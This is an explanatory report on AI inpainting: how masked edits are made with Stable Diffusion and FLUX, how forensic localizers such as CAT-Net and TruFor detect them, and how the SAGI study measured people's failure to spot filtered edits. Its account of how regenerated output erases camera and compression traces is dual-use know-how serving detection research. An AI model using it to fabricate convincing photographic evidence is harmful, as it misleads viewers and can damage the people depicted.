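# AI Inpainting and Image Authenticity: How Masked Edits Change What a Photograph Says, and How They Can Be Detected

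## Background: editing part of a photograph, and how edits used to be found

Inpainting means filling a chosen region of an image with new content that fits its surroundings. Art restorers first used the word for repainting damaged patches of a canvas. In image-editing software, it came to mean deleting an object by extending the background across the gap. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a survey of ways to check images and video, introduces the term in this sense. Now a user can also mark a region and type a description of what should be there, and a generative model draws it.

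Suppose a photograph shows a bus driver at lunch in the depot canteen, with a glass of water next to the plate. Someone marks the glass, types "a glass of beer", and a few seconds later has a picture of a driver drinking during a shift. The marked area is the mask, a map of which pixels the software should replace. It could be a simple rectangle around the glass. A segmentation mask instead follows the object's outline, and is usually drawn by a segmentation model, a network trained to trace objects. The glass might fill one percent of the frame. Everything else (the face, the uniform, the clock on the canteen wall) looks the same as before, which is the main reason the result is believable. This is a semantic edit, meaning one that changes what a viewer would conclude about the scene, even if it changes few pixels.

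Disputes about such pictures tend to confuse three questions: whether anyone changed the pixels, whether AI was involved, and whether the meaning changed. Almost any combination of answers is possible. When a social network recompresses an upload, it alters nearly every pixel without changing the meaning. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, warn that a file's structure may show that a picture was processed without showing whether a platform recompressed it or a person edited it first. Someone who sharpens a blurry photograph with a generative model has used AI, ordinarily without changing the meaning, yet Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, note that such processing can set off detectors of AI-generated images. An unedited photograph of a flood misleads people when it is posted with the wrong year and town. Verdoliva's survey distinguishes digital integrity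 (the pixels and their history) from semantic integrity (whether the picture agrees with its context and with other evidence). Someone could also have pasted the beer in from another photograph by hand, without AI. Forensic software mostly addresses the first two questions, so someone who knows what was in the glass has to judge whether the picture misleads.

### What a pasted region brings with it

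Traditional splicing means pasting a region from one photograph into another, and it was long the obvious way to add something to a picture. (If the region comes from the same photograph, the edit is called copy-move.) A careful splice can fool the eye, but it is harder to hide from measurement, because every stage between the lens and the saved file leaves faint marks on a digital photograph. Everything originally in the frame went through the same stages, while a pasted region may have come from a different lens, sensor or camera software, and has almost certainly been saved an additional time. Schetinger, Iuliani and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition*, describe the analyst's work as a search for patterns where there should be none, or for gaps in patterns that should be there.

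The most distinctive of these marks, photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), comes from the sensor. Some cells of a sensor consistently record more light than reaches them, and others record less (Farid, 2015, *Photo Forensics*). If the light falling on a pixel is *x*, the sensor records roughly *f* · *x*, where *f* is very close to 1 but differs slightly from pixel to pixel. These differences come from irregularities in the silicon. They stay stable over time and appear to be unique to each sensor.

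In 2006 Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, turned this into a test for forgery. They first built a reference pattern for a camera. They ran many of its photographs (300 in their experiments; they recommend more than 50) through a denoising filter, subtracted each filtered version from its original, and averaged the residues. Scenes and random noise average out, leaving the fixed pattern. They then extracted the same kind of residue from a suspect region and measured its correlation with the matching patch of the reference. To decide how low a correlation indicates forgery, they measured the correlations of 9,000 regions that did not contain that patch's pattern, taken from 90 photographs by nine cameras. If the suspect region's correlation was typical of those regions, they declared it forged.

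They tried this on six forgeries of their own. In one, they replaced a man's head with his head from another shot by the same camera. The test flagged all six altered regions, both before and after JPEG compression at quality 70. It detected the head even though both shots came from the same sensor. The pattern is tied to positions on the sensor, so a region that is moved or resized no longer lines up with it.

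All of this requires the camera or several photographs taken with it, and these are seldom available for a picture of unknown origin. PRNU is also hard to detect in some parts of an image. Because it scales with the light, it nearly vanishes in very dark areas. It is absent where the sensor has saturated to pure white, and fine texture can hide it. Lukáš and colleagues caution analysts not to mistake such areas for forged ones.

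JPEG compression leaves traces that an analyst can find from the file alone. The format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 numbers, its DCT coefficients, which measure how much coarse and fine variation the block contains. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step, which loses detail. Rounding again with a different step leaves gaps in the values. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a picture saved at quality 70 and then at quality 90, which changes the step for one coefficient from 7 to 2. After the first save, that coefficient can only be 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. The second save divides these values by 2 and rounds them, which gives 0, 3 or 4, 7, 10 or 11, 14 and so on, but never 1, 2, 5 or 6. A histogram of that coefficient over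 a twice-saved area therefore has gaps at regular intervals.

In a spliced photograph, the background has usually gone through JPEG compression twice, once in the camera and once when the forger saved the result. The pasted region may have too, but its old grid of 8-by-8 blocks can sit in 64 positions relative to the new one, and only one of them lines up. So with probability 63/64 the new blocks cut across the old ones and blur away the first rounding, which leaves a histogram without gaps, as if the region had been saved only once. Sometimes the old grid is still detectable as a faint lattice misaligned with the rest of the picture.

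Fitting the glass into the scene adds traces of its own. To resize or rotate it, the software computes new pixels from neighbouring ones, which introduces a periodic correlation that the surrounding pixels lack. Softening the cut leaves blur along the edge. Lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, producing colour fringes that vary with position in the frame, so Böhme and Kirchner list these fringes among the things to check when a region may have moved. A sceptical viewer would first check the direction of the light, the shadows and the perspective, but these can be weak evidence. Lukáš and colleagues point out that a lighting check may fail when both photographs had similar light, or when the day was overcast and the light had no clear direction.

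Most of these traces are fragile. In Verdoliva's survey, methods based on JPEG artifacts correctly located two forgeries, a copy-move and a splice, but did much worse after the images were mildly recompressed (quality 90) or reduced to 90 percent of their original size. Methods based on noise patterns held up better. Social networks routinely recompress and resize pictures, so failing to find traces proves little. Schetinger and colleagues grade forensic findings from 0 (no evidence of alteration) to 4 (the analyst can name the technique). Their grade 0 covers both untouched pictures and successful forgeries, because the analyst cannot tell them apart.

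### CAT-Net, Noiseprint++ and TruFor

Forgery localization means marking which pixels of an image someone manipulated. Its basic principle has hardly changed in twenty years. *DocQT* (2026), a paper about forged documents, still treats noise patterns, compression artifacts and breaks at boundaries as the clues that matter, but neural networks now detect these clues. Three designs from before 2025 come up often in work on inpainting.

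CAT-Net, by Kwon and colleagues, automates the JPEG argument. Half of the network processes ordinary pixels, and the other half processes the file's DCT coefficients and its table of rounding steps. The second half was harder to build because image networks apply the same filter at every position, whereas the meaning of a DCT coefficient depends on its place within the block. Kwon and colleagues therefore recoded each coefficient as 21 yes-or-no layers, one for each size from 0 to 19 and one for 20 and above, and arranged the filters to compare coefficients of the same frequency. They first trained this half on about a million images to tell one JPEG save from two, and it was right 93.9 percent of the time. Standard networks given pixels or raw coefficients failed to learn the task and labelled every image as saved once, which was correct for 54.1 percent. The full network, which includes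 the pretrained half, maps the probability that each pixel was tampered with.

Noiseprint++ works from a photograph's noise and does not need the camera that took it. Its predecessor, *Noiseprint* (2018), is a network that converts any single photograph into an image-sized pattern that suppresses the scene and keeps the camera's traces. The pattern is less precise than PRNU because it identifies a camera model, not an individual device. However, Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018), in *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that it is less affected by leftover scene content and located forgeries better than their PRNU-based reference method.

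The original Noiseprint was weak against changes made to a picture after it left the camera. Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, built Noiseprint++ to handle these changes as well. They collected 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models and put them through random mixtures of resizing, recompression and changes of brightness or contrast, with 512 possible editing histories in all. They then cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the results. The network is trained to give two patches the same noise pattern if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different patterns if they differ in any of these. This stage uses no forged images. A splice shows up because its noise pattern differs from that of its surroundings.

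TruFor combines Noiseprint++ with the visible picture. Its network processes the image and its noise pattern in two parallel branches that exchange information, then outputs a map of anomalies. Untouched areas can also have odd statistics, so the system produces a confidence map that estimates how far to trust the anomaly map at each pixel. A final step weights the anomalies by that confidence and condenses them into one integrity score for the whole picture. Guillaro and colleagues added these steps to limit false alarms. Where forged pictures are rare, a detector with even a moderate error rate will flag many more authentic pictures than forged ones, and could do more harm than good.

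They also state that TruFor cannot detect a fully generated image. This is to be expected, because the method relies on contrast between parts of an image, and a picture with a single origin offers little.

CAT-Net and TruFor remain standard baselines. Mareen and colleagues (2026) ran both, as did Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) in *DinoLizer*. *DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) keeps TruFor's architecture but replaces its Noiseprint++ component.

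### What changes with inpainting

An analyst can sometimes expose a splice by finding the source of the pasted object on the web, but an inpainted glass of beer has no donor photograph to find. The model also generates the new region to match its surroundings, including light and perspective, so the mismatches a sceptical viewer might notice are less likely.

The beer never passed through a sensor, so it has no PRNU, no traces of a camera model and no earlier JPEG grid. In an otherwise untouched photograph, its noise and compression should make it stand out about as clearly as a pasted object would. But the rest of the photograph may have been altered too.

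Many inpainting tools use a latent diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the image. A pair of networks called a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image and later turns the result back into pixels. This rebuilds the whole frame, including the areas outside the edit.

An inpainting tool can copy the masked region from the rebuilt frame into the original photograph. This gives a pasted-back output, in which all pixels outside the mask are the original ones. Or it can return the whole rebuilt frame, a fully regenerated output in which every pixel has passed through the autoencoder, though only the masked region changed in meaning. Mareen and colleagues show the difference on a photograph into which they inpainted skis. Close up, the fully regenerated version has slightly different teeth, sunglasses and beard, all outside the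 mask, but hardly anyone would notice at normal size. Adobe Firefly, as they used it through Photoshop, gives only pasted-back output, while users of open models such as Stable Diffusion can keep either.

Researchers usually call pasted-back output "spliced" (SP) and abbreviate fully regenerated output as FR. "Spliced" is defensible as a description of the traces, since the image combines parts with different histories, and Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos write of "effectively spliced" outputs. But there is no second photograph, and anyone who reads "spliced" in its older sense of joining two photographs will mistake good scores on SP images for evidence about cut-and-paste forgeries.

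The two outputs pose almost different problems for a localizer. Pasted-back output preserves the contrast that CAT-Net and TruFor exploit, between the edited region and a surrounding frame that still has its original camera noise and JPEG compression traces. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos argue that in fully regenerated output, the autoencoder disrupts those traces across the whole image, which removes the contrast. The wall behind the driver has then been through much the same recent processing as the beer. The TGIF2 benchmark measures how much this reduces localizers' performance.

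### Two tasks and three scores

Synthetic image detection, unlike localization, gives a whole image one score for how likely it is to be AI-generated. When a model has regenerated every pixel, such a detector may correctly give a high score, but the score doesn't show that the beer is the part that matters. When the edit is pasted back into the original photograph, the overall statistics remain largely authentic if 99 percent of the pixels are original. Doi and colleagues observe that this is why whole-image detectors often miss small inpainted regions.

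Researchers score a localization map by how well it overlaps the true edited region. Suppose the canteen photograph has a million pixels and the mask covered 10,000 of them. A localizer marks 8,000 pixels, and 6,000 of those are inside the mask. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the pixels that both regions share by the pixels that lie in at least one of them:

IoU = 6,000 / (10,000 + 8,000 − 6,000) = 0.50

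F1 counts the shared pixels twice and divides by the sum of the two areas:

F1 = (2 × 6,000) / (10,000 + 8,000) ≈ 0.67

F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision (6,000 of the 8,000 marked pixels were edited, or 0.75) and recall (6,000 of the 10,000 edited pixels were marked, or 0.60). F1 and IoU both run from 0 to 1, but F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so an F1 from one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU from another. Plain accuracy would be useless here because a localizer that marked nothing would be right about 99 percent of the pixels, even though its F1 would be 0.

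These scores depend on a cut-off, because the map gives the probability that each pixel was edited, and only pixels above the cut-off are counted as edited. Mareen and colleagues and Doi and colleagues both set it at 0.5. Guillaro and colleagues also report F1 at the best cut-off for each image, which nobody could choose without already knowing which pixels were edited. Averaged over eight test sets, TruFor's F1 is 0.785 with the best cut-off for each image and 0.696 with the fixed cut-off.

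Detectors that give one score per image are usually measured by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine photograph, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on a particular cut-off. Mareen and colleagues prefer it for detection because some detectors call too many images fake, which inflates their F1. However, a high AUC does not guarantee accurate verdicts. When Guillaro and colleagues used the highest value in the anomaly map as the score for the whole image, the AUC on their own test images was 0.974, but the cut-off was in the wrong place, so the accuracy of the verdicts was only 0.505, barely better than chance.

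## Stable Diffusion inpainting: one masked edit, step by step

Stable Diffusion is a family of latent diffusion models that anyone can download and run. Ten of the twelve inpainting datasets that Mareen and colleagues compare contain edits made with some version of it, so much of what researchers know about detecting inpainting comes from studying Stable Diffusion's edits. Turning the bus driver's water into beer with such a model takes a mask, a prompt and typically ten to fifty rounds of removing noise.

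### Outlining the glass

*Inpaint Anything* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lets users select an object with a click instead of painting a mask by hand, which is fiddly. It combines existing models and required no new training. Segment Anything (SAM), a segmentation model that Meta released in 2023, takes the click and outlines the object under the cursor. A second model then fills the outlined area. To remove the object, the system uses LaMa, an inpainting network that takes no prompt and continues the surroundings. To replace it, the system uses Stable Diffusion with a typed description. The system can also keep the object and generate everything around it.

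Most of Yu and colleagues' practical advice is about connecting the models. SAM's outlines can have ragged edges or holes, so they dilate the mask, growing it outward by some number of pixels. When the user wants new content, they grow it a lot to leave room for it, since a tall beer glass won't fit inside the silhouette of a tumbler. They support all this with sample pictures, some from their own phones, but give no scores, so the paper shows that the chain can work but not how often it does.

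Newer versions don't need the click. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every match. It scores whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture and how well each candidate region fits, then multiplies the two scores. On a data-centre GPU, the model takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture with more than a hundred detected objects. In the canteen picture, typing "glass" would return a mask for every glass, and the user would keep the mask for the one next to the plate.

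Some objects have no single correct outline. Carion and colleagues give the example of whether "mirror" includes the frame, and they collected test annotations from three experts partly because of such cases. In an edit, the difficult choice is usually whether the mask should include the object's shadow. If the mask follows the glass exactly, the old glass's shadow and reflection stay on the table, and the new glass has to match them.

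### Shrinking the picture and the mask

The user now types "a glass of beer", or lets software choose the prompt. A text encoder converts the words into numbers that guide every later step. Yu and colleagues found that short, plain prompts usually gave satisfactory results.

Meanwhile the encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, compresses the photograph. It divides the width and height by 8 and stores four numbers at each position, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,145,728 numbers. Its compressed version, called the latent, is a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four numbers each, or 65,536 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. Each cell roughly represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

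Compression makes the editing fast. Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022) developed the procedure described here in *Blended Latent Diffusion* by adapting their earlier method, which worked directly on pixels. On the same GPU, the latent version produced one image in 6 seconds, compared with 27 for the pixel version.

The mask has to be scaled down to the same grid. Suppose the glass covers 1 percent of the frame and dilation adds a margin of about 50 pixels on every side. The mask then covers roughly 4 percent of the frame, which is about 41,900 pixels, or about 655 of the 16,384 cells. Where the outline crosses a cell, the whole cell must count as either inside or outside, so the edge of the edit can shift by a few pixels.

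This hardly matters for a glass, but it can ruin an edit to something thin, because a strap four pixels wide fills only half a cell. Avrahami and colleagues found that thin masks sometimes left the picture unchanged, and they traced the cause by decoding the half-finished latents. With the prompt "fire", reddish patches appeared in the early steps, when the process settles only rough colours and shapes, then vanished as the surrounding original overwrote them. To prevent this, they start with a widened mask and gradually shrink it to its true size. This made edits such as "green smoke" work, but the method still struggled with the fine detail of a "green bracelet".

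### The blending loop

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, software takes a clean latent *z*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*z*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ · *z*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*

As the step number *t* increases, *ᾱ*ₜ falls from close to 1 to close to 0, and the latent goes from nearly clean to almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and a caption. To generate a picture from scratch, the software starts with pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

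On its own this would generate a new canteen with a new driver in it. To confine the change to the glass, Avrahami and colleagues first add noise to the encoded photograph, up to a chosen starting level. They then repeat the same operations until no noise is left. The denoiser processes the entire grid, guided by the prompt, and produces a slightly cleaner version, *z*_gen. Separately, the software goes back to the encoded original and adds just enough fresh noise to bring it to the same level, which gives *z*_ref. Then it combines the two:

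*z* = *m* · *z*_gen + (1 − *m*) · *z*_ref

Here *m* is the shrunken mask, which is 1 in every cell the edit should replace and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication works cell by cell. Where *m* is 1, the second term disappears and the cell keeps its generated value. Where *m* is 0, the first term disappears and the cell goes back to the noised original. The result, *z*, is the input for the next round. *Order within Chaos* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on locating such edits, gives the same rule with step numbers.

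For example, the encoder might give one number in a cell on the driver's face the value 0.80. Partway through denoising, when *ᾱ* is 0.25, the noised original is 0.5 × 0.80 plus 0.87 times a random draw, or about 0.57 if the draw is 0.20. The denoiser might output 0.31 for the same position, but the mask is 0 there, so the next step uses 0.57. In a cell inside the glass, the next step would use the denoiser's value.

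The software adds noise to *z*_ref, even though it has the clean original, because the denoiser was trained on latents that were equally noisy all over. A clean canteen around a noisy hole would be unlike anything in that training. In the last round the required noise is zero, so every unmasked cell holds exactly the value that the encoder first gave it.

Blending at every step means that the denoiser always works on a grid that includes the real surroundings. If the model instead generated a whole picture and the masked cells were copied across only at the end, the beer would come from a different canteen scene, with its own lighting and table. A freshly blended latent may be inconsistent at the edge of the mask, but the next denoising step makes the two parts fit together.

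Because the process starts from random noise, the same inputs give a different beer each time. Avrahami and colleagues therefore generate a batch and rank it with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. In a test on 50 images, with random masks and with object names as prompts, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 29 percent of all results and in 54 percent of the top-ranked ones. The figures for their pixel-based method were 10 and 36 percent. These figures are low, but a random mask may put an object somewhere implausible, such as an hourglass in the middle of the sky, and someone with a plausible edit in mind would choose a better spot. The ranking scores only the masked area, so the top-ranked result can show a good beer that doesn't fit the rest of the room.

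### What the decoder does to the rest

The decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, redraws even the unmasked areas slightly differently, because the encoder discarded detail that the decoder cannot recover. Avrahami and colleagues report that encoding and decoding a picture, even without editing it, often changes it visibly, especially in faces and lettering. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that many AI-image detectors respond more to this side effect than to the edit.

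Avrahami and colleagues tried pasting the original pixels back outside the mask, but this left visible seams because the decoder had not generated both sides together. A standard technique for hiding seams shifted the colours of the edit, and searching for a better latent made the picture too smooth. Briefly retraining the decoder for each photograph worked best. They adjusted its weights to minimise the difference from the edited result inside the mask plus 100 times the difference from the original outside it, which raised the time per image from 6 seconds to 25. For a forensic analyst, the output still counts as fully regenerated because every pixel comes from a decoder, but that decoder has been trained to imitate one particular photograph.

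According to Mareen and colleagues, Adobe Firefly deals with the seams more simply, by adding a gradient border around the pasted region. They did not paste edits from Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version, back into the original photos because it discolours the whole frame, which would have made the patch obvious.

### Models trained for inpainting, and methods without a latent

Blending works with a generator that wasn't trained for editing, but the denoiser receives the surroundings only with noise added, and that noise is heavy in the early rounds. A model fine-tuned for inpainting receives them without noise. In Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, the denoiser has five input channels in addition to the usual four for the noisy latent. Four of the added channels carry the encoded photograph with the masked area blanked out, and the fifth carries the mask. The weights for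 these channels started at zero, so the new network initially behaved like the old one. Its developers then trained it for 440,000 steps on pictures with artificial masks, a quarter of which covered the entire frame. Stability AI's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-inpainting*, the model card for the next generation, describes the same arrangement with 200,000 steps of extra training.

A third option leaves the generator unchanged and attaches a smaller network, an adapter, that feeds in the mask and context. The choice among these designs matters less for forensics than one might expect because, as Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos point out, the decoder redraws the whole frame in all of them.

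That is not true of methods that work on pixels throughout. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) applies the blending rule to the image itself, with no encoder or decoder. (In its equation *m* marks the pixels to keep, so the two terms swap places.) At the last step the known pixels return essentially unchanged, which has the same effect as pasting them back from the original afterwards.

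Lugmayr and colleagues also found a flaw in plain blending. When they masked part of a dog, the model filled the gap with fur that matched the coat's texture but formed no sensible part of a dog. They argue that the software draws the known region at each step without regard to what the model has generated so far, and that later steps make smaller changes, so early mistakes persist. To fix this, they add noise again after a step and repeat the denoising, which gives the model more chances to make the two regions consistent. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions, and each repetition adds running time. *RePaint* also takes no prompt, so it would fill the space next to the plate with something plausible, but the user could not ask for beer.

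### FLUX

FLUX.1, a newer family of models, changes two parts of this machinery. It replaces the noise-prediction scheme with flow matching. In the simplest version, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between picture and noise:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · *z*₀ + *t* · *ε*

Now *t* runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns the direction along the line, *ε* − *z*₀. To generate an image, the software starts at the noise end and moves backward along the predicted direction. FLUX.1 also replaces the U-Net, the denoiser in the Stable Diffusion versions described so far, with a transformer. A U-Net mostly applies local filters on grids of several sizes. A transformer compares every patch of the latent with every other patch and with the words of the prompt.

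The blending rule still works after both changes, because it needs only a generated latent and a reference latent at the same stage. *ReFlex* (2025), an editing method for flow-matching models, uses it in the same form. FLUX.1 also seems able to inpaint without special training. Mareen and colleagues ran two general-purpose variants and FLUX.1 Fill, which its makers fine-tuned for inpainting, and the general-purpose variants produced better images on average. One of those two, FLUX.1 [schnell], is distilled to produce an image in one to four steps.

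### Four percent of the pixels

Engineers often measure how close two pictures are with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values, and converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two photographs agree more closely. Suppose an edit changes the 4 percent of pixels under the mask by 50 levels (root mean square), and the software pastes back the original pixels everywhere else. The mean squared error is then 0.04 × 50² = 100. Since the largest value a colour channel can take is 255, the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/100), or about 28 dB.

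Brightening every pixel of the original, with its glass of water, by 10 levels also gives a mean squared error of 10² = 100 and a PSNR of 28 dB. The brightened picture is only slightly different to look at, while the inpainted one could lose the driver a job. The score could also have been the same if the user had typed "a glass of milk". PSNR is based on the average error over all pixels, regardless of what they depict, so an edit to a small area scores well however much it changes what the photograph says.

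Regenerating the whole image barely changes the PSNR. If the decoder also changes the remaining 96 percent of pixels by 5 levels, the mean squared error rises from 100 to 124 and the PSNR falls to 27.2 dB, even though the forensic traces in the background may be gone. PSNR is more useful outside the mask, where nothing should have changed. Mareen and colleagues compute it only there, to check how faithfully the model preserved the rest of the image.

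A 4 percent mask is also realistic. It is about the median size in the benchmark by Nebioglu and colleagues, where roughly three-quarters of the masks cover at most a fifth of the picture.

### Five kinds of semantic edit

Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2022), in *Blended Diffusion for Text-Driven Editing of Natural Images*, demonstrate adding, removing, replacing and altering objects and changing the background. They also extend pictures beyond their original frame, which adds to a scene more than it edits one. In the canteen, the first five might look like this:

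| Edit | What the mask covers | What the model generates | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The plate of food | Bare table | The driver came only to drink |
| Insert | An empty patch of table | A second beer | This is not the first one |
| Replace | The glass of water | A glass of beer | The driver drinks during a shift |
| Change an attribute | The hands of the wall clock | Hands in a new position | It happened at another hour |
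| Change the background | Everything except driver and table | A pub | The driver left the depot |

Segmentation suits removal and replacement, where there is an object to outline. For an insertion, the object isn't in the photo yet, so the user draws a shape or a box. To change the background, the software outlines the driver and table and then inverts the mask, so the edit may cover most of the frame.

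Removal is difficult for a prompted model because a prompt describes what should be present. A generator filling a plate-shaped hole on a dining table may well add another plate, which is a good reason to use LaMa for removal, as Yu and colleagues do. The categories also overlap. The same beer is a change of attribute if the glass stays and only its contents turn amber. None of the categories is deceptive in itself, since people routinely remove things like litter bins from holiday pictures.

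### Editors that need no mask

Many people now edit photographs by typing requests such as "make the water a beer" into a chat window. ChatGPT Images 2.5 is the clearest example of mass use in late 2026. OpenAI released it to users on every tier on 8 September. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's image products generate more than 3 billion pictures a week. That count includes pictures generated from scratch, so the number of edits is lower.

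Google's Nano Banana models and Meta AI's image generator are the usual points of comparison for ChatGPT. In July, Schwartz (2026) ran the same five prompts through all three for *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete*. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) reported that neither model won all four of its tests, and TechRadar's *I put Nano Banana 2.1 up against ChatGPT* found Google's successor model very close to ChatGPT. These reviews show that these were the leading consumer tools, but they don't include user numbers.

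Without a mask, the software has to determine where to edit from the words. One way is to use the attention maps that a text-to-image model computes as it generates a picture. Each map records how strongly each part of the picture depends on one word of the prompt. The survey *Image Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the method Prompt-to-Prompt edits by adjusting these maps during generation. If the user changes "water" to "beer" and the software carries over the maps for the other words, the layout of the scene largely stays the same.

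*ReFlex* turns the map for the word that is to change into a mask by smoothing it and applying a threshold that sets each cell to 1 or 0. It then uses this mask for blending during the first steps of generation. Someone still has to choose the word.

The other way uses no region. The model takes the photograph and the instruction and generates a complete new picture, having learned from before-and-after examples to reproduce whatever the instruction doesn't cover. Chat-based editors usually work this way. No step copies the old values back, so the driver's face stays the same only as far as the model redraws it accurately.

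OpenAI's description of its product is consistent with this. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* promises changes of setting or style "while retaining more of the details", which suggests that the tool does not restore every untouched pixel. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools*, reports that the system is more reliable than before at changing one part of an image without altering the others. The system also lets users attach comments to an image for more targeted edits. A comment can indicate where the change belongs, but it constrains the edit less than a mask, which fixes the cells that must not change.

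This makes localizers harder to score. For a masked edit, a researcher can compare the localizer's map with the mask and compute F1 or IoU. An instruction edit has no mask, and the pictures before and after it differ slightly almost everywhere. Someone has to decide how large a difference counts, and whether a faintly altered collar on the driver's uniform is part of the edit along with the beer.

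## The SAGI experiment: automatic edits and whether people notice them

Researchers need tens of thousands of masked edits to train and score localizers. Making them by hand requires picking an object in each photograph, thinking of a replacement that suits the scene, and throwing away the failures. In *SAGI*, a paper from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues automated all of these steps and produced 95,839 edited images. They then asked 42 people to look for the edits in a sample of the images.

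### Choosing the object and the prompt

The pipeline starts with a list of the objects in a photograph and a short caption. Some of the source photographs come with both. For the others, a segmentation model finds the objects and a captioning model writes the caption. Using only this text, a language model (ChatGPT 3.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then chooses one object and writes a prompt for its replacement. For the canteen photograph, it might receive "person, glass, plate, clock" and "a bus driver eating lunch in a canteen", then choose the glass and write the prompt "a cold glass of beer with a little foam".

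"Semantically aligned" refers to this step, in which a language model is meant to choose objects and prompts as a person who knew the content of the scene would. The model can stand in for that person because it was trained on so much human writing. Sometimes it fails, as when it proposed replacing a train with a hot air balloon. The term also doesn't describe whether an edit misleads anyone about something important. The published examples include a golden retriever and an apple that adds "a pop of color".

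Five inpainting pipelines, most based on Stable Diffusion, then make the edits. One of them, Inpaint Anything, also removes objects. About one image in six goes through a second round with a different mask and prompt. The dataset contains both pasted-back and fully regenerated output.

### Filtering by realism

GPT-4o, a model that takes images as well as text, filters the edits. It first checks whether the edited picture looks realistic. If so, it compares the edit with the original and either picks the more realistic one or rates them equal. It then repeats the comparison with the pictures in the opposite order. An edit counts as "deceiving" if GPT-4o picks it at least once or rates the pair equal both times. It counts as "non-deceiving" if GPT-4o picks the original both times, or picks it once and rates the pair equal the other time.

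The swap makes the method "uncertainty guided". Changing the order doesn't alter either picture, so a different answer suggests that the pair is hard to rank. But the name fits only loosely, because an edit that GPT-4o picks both times also passes, even though that answer is stable. Edits would also pass if the model simply picked whichever picture came first.

### What 35 percent measures

The human study used 1,000 images: 500 untouched photographs, 250 deceiving edits and 250 non-deceiving ones. All the edits came from the half of the test set with the highest automatic quality scores, which excluded the worst failures. An earlier version of the paper, *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark* (2025), reports that the 42 participants were 26 men, 6 women and 10 people who did not give their sex, and that 19 of them were aged 18 to 24. They viewed the images in batches of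 20, decided whether each contained inpainting, and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Each image received three to five assessments, or roughly 70 to 120 per person on average.

Participants identified 73.7 percent of the non-deceiving edits and 35.2 percent of the deceiving ones. Their boxes were also less accurate on the deceiving edits, with an IoU of 0.13 compared with 0.40.

Participants caught 35 percent of the edits that the filter kept and 74 percent of those it rejected. Both groups came from the same pipeline, so the abstract's description of a drop from 74 to 35 percent "after applying our pipeline" is easy to misread. Across all the edits, before filtering, participants caught 54.9 percent, so the filter lowered their success by about 20 percentage points. The study had no comparison group of edits made with plain object labels, so it can't show whether the elaborate prompts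 made edits more believable.

People scored 35 percent, worse than a coin toss, but this figure covers only edited pictures. People who see nothing wrong with a picture will usually call it genuine, so convincing edits can push the score well below 50 percent. Someone who called every picture genuine would score 0 percent on the edited pictures and 100 percent on the untouched photographs.

A fairer test is how often the same people called a genuine photograph edited. The earlier version gives their accuracy on all 1,000 images as 67 percent in its table (69 in the text). If they judged 54.9 percent of the edited half correctly, they must have judged roughly 79 percent of the untouched half correctly and called the other 21 percent or so edited. They called 35 percent of the deceiving edits edited, so they could still tell these from genuine photographs a little. In an even mix of the two,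 they would have been right about 57 percent of the time.

And these were people who knew that they were looking for inpainting. Someone scrolling past a picture of a driver's lunch is not, and would probably catch fewer. On the other hand, 42 mostly young volunteers are a narrow sample. (The Inpainting Exchange experiment, described later, had 153 participants.)

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ranked the edits with QAlign, a model that predicts how people would rate an image's aesthetics. Participants caught 61.3 percent of the edits in the better-looking half and 48.4 percent in the other, so attractive edits were not harder to spot. In a separate test on 900 photographs, prompts written by a language model raised several aesthetic scores compared with plain labels but hardly changed technical quality. The detection result weakens this evidence for the prompts, because a more attractive edit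 is not necessarily more believable.

### What training on the edits gained

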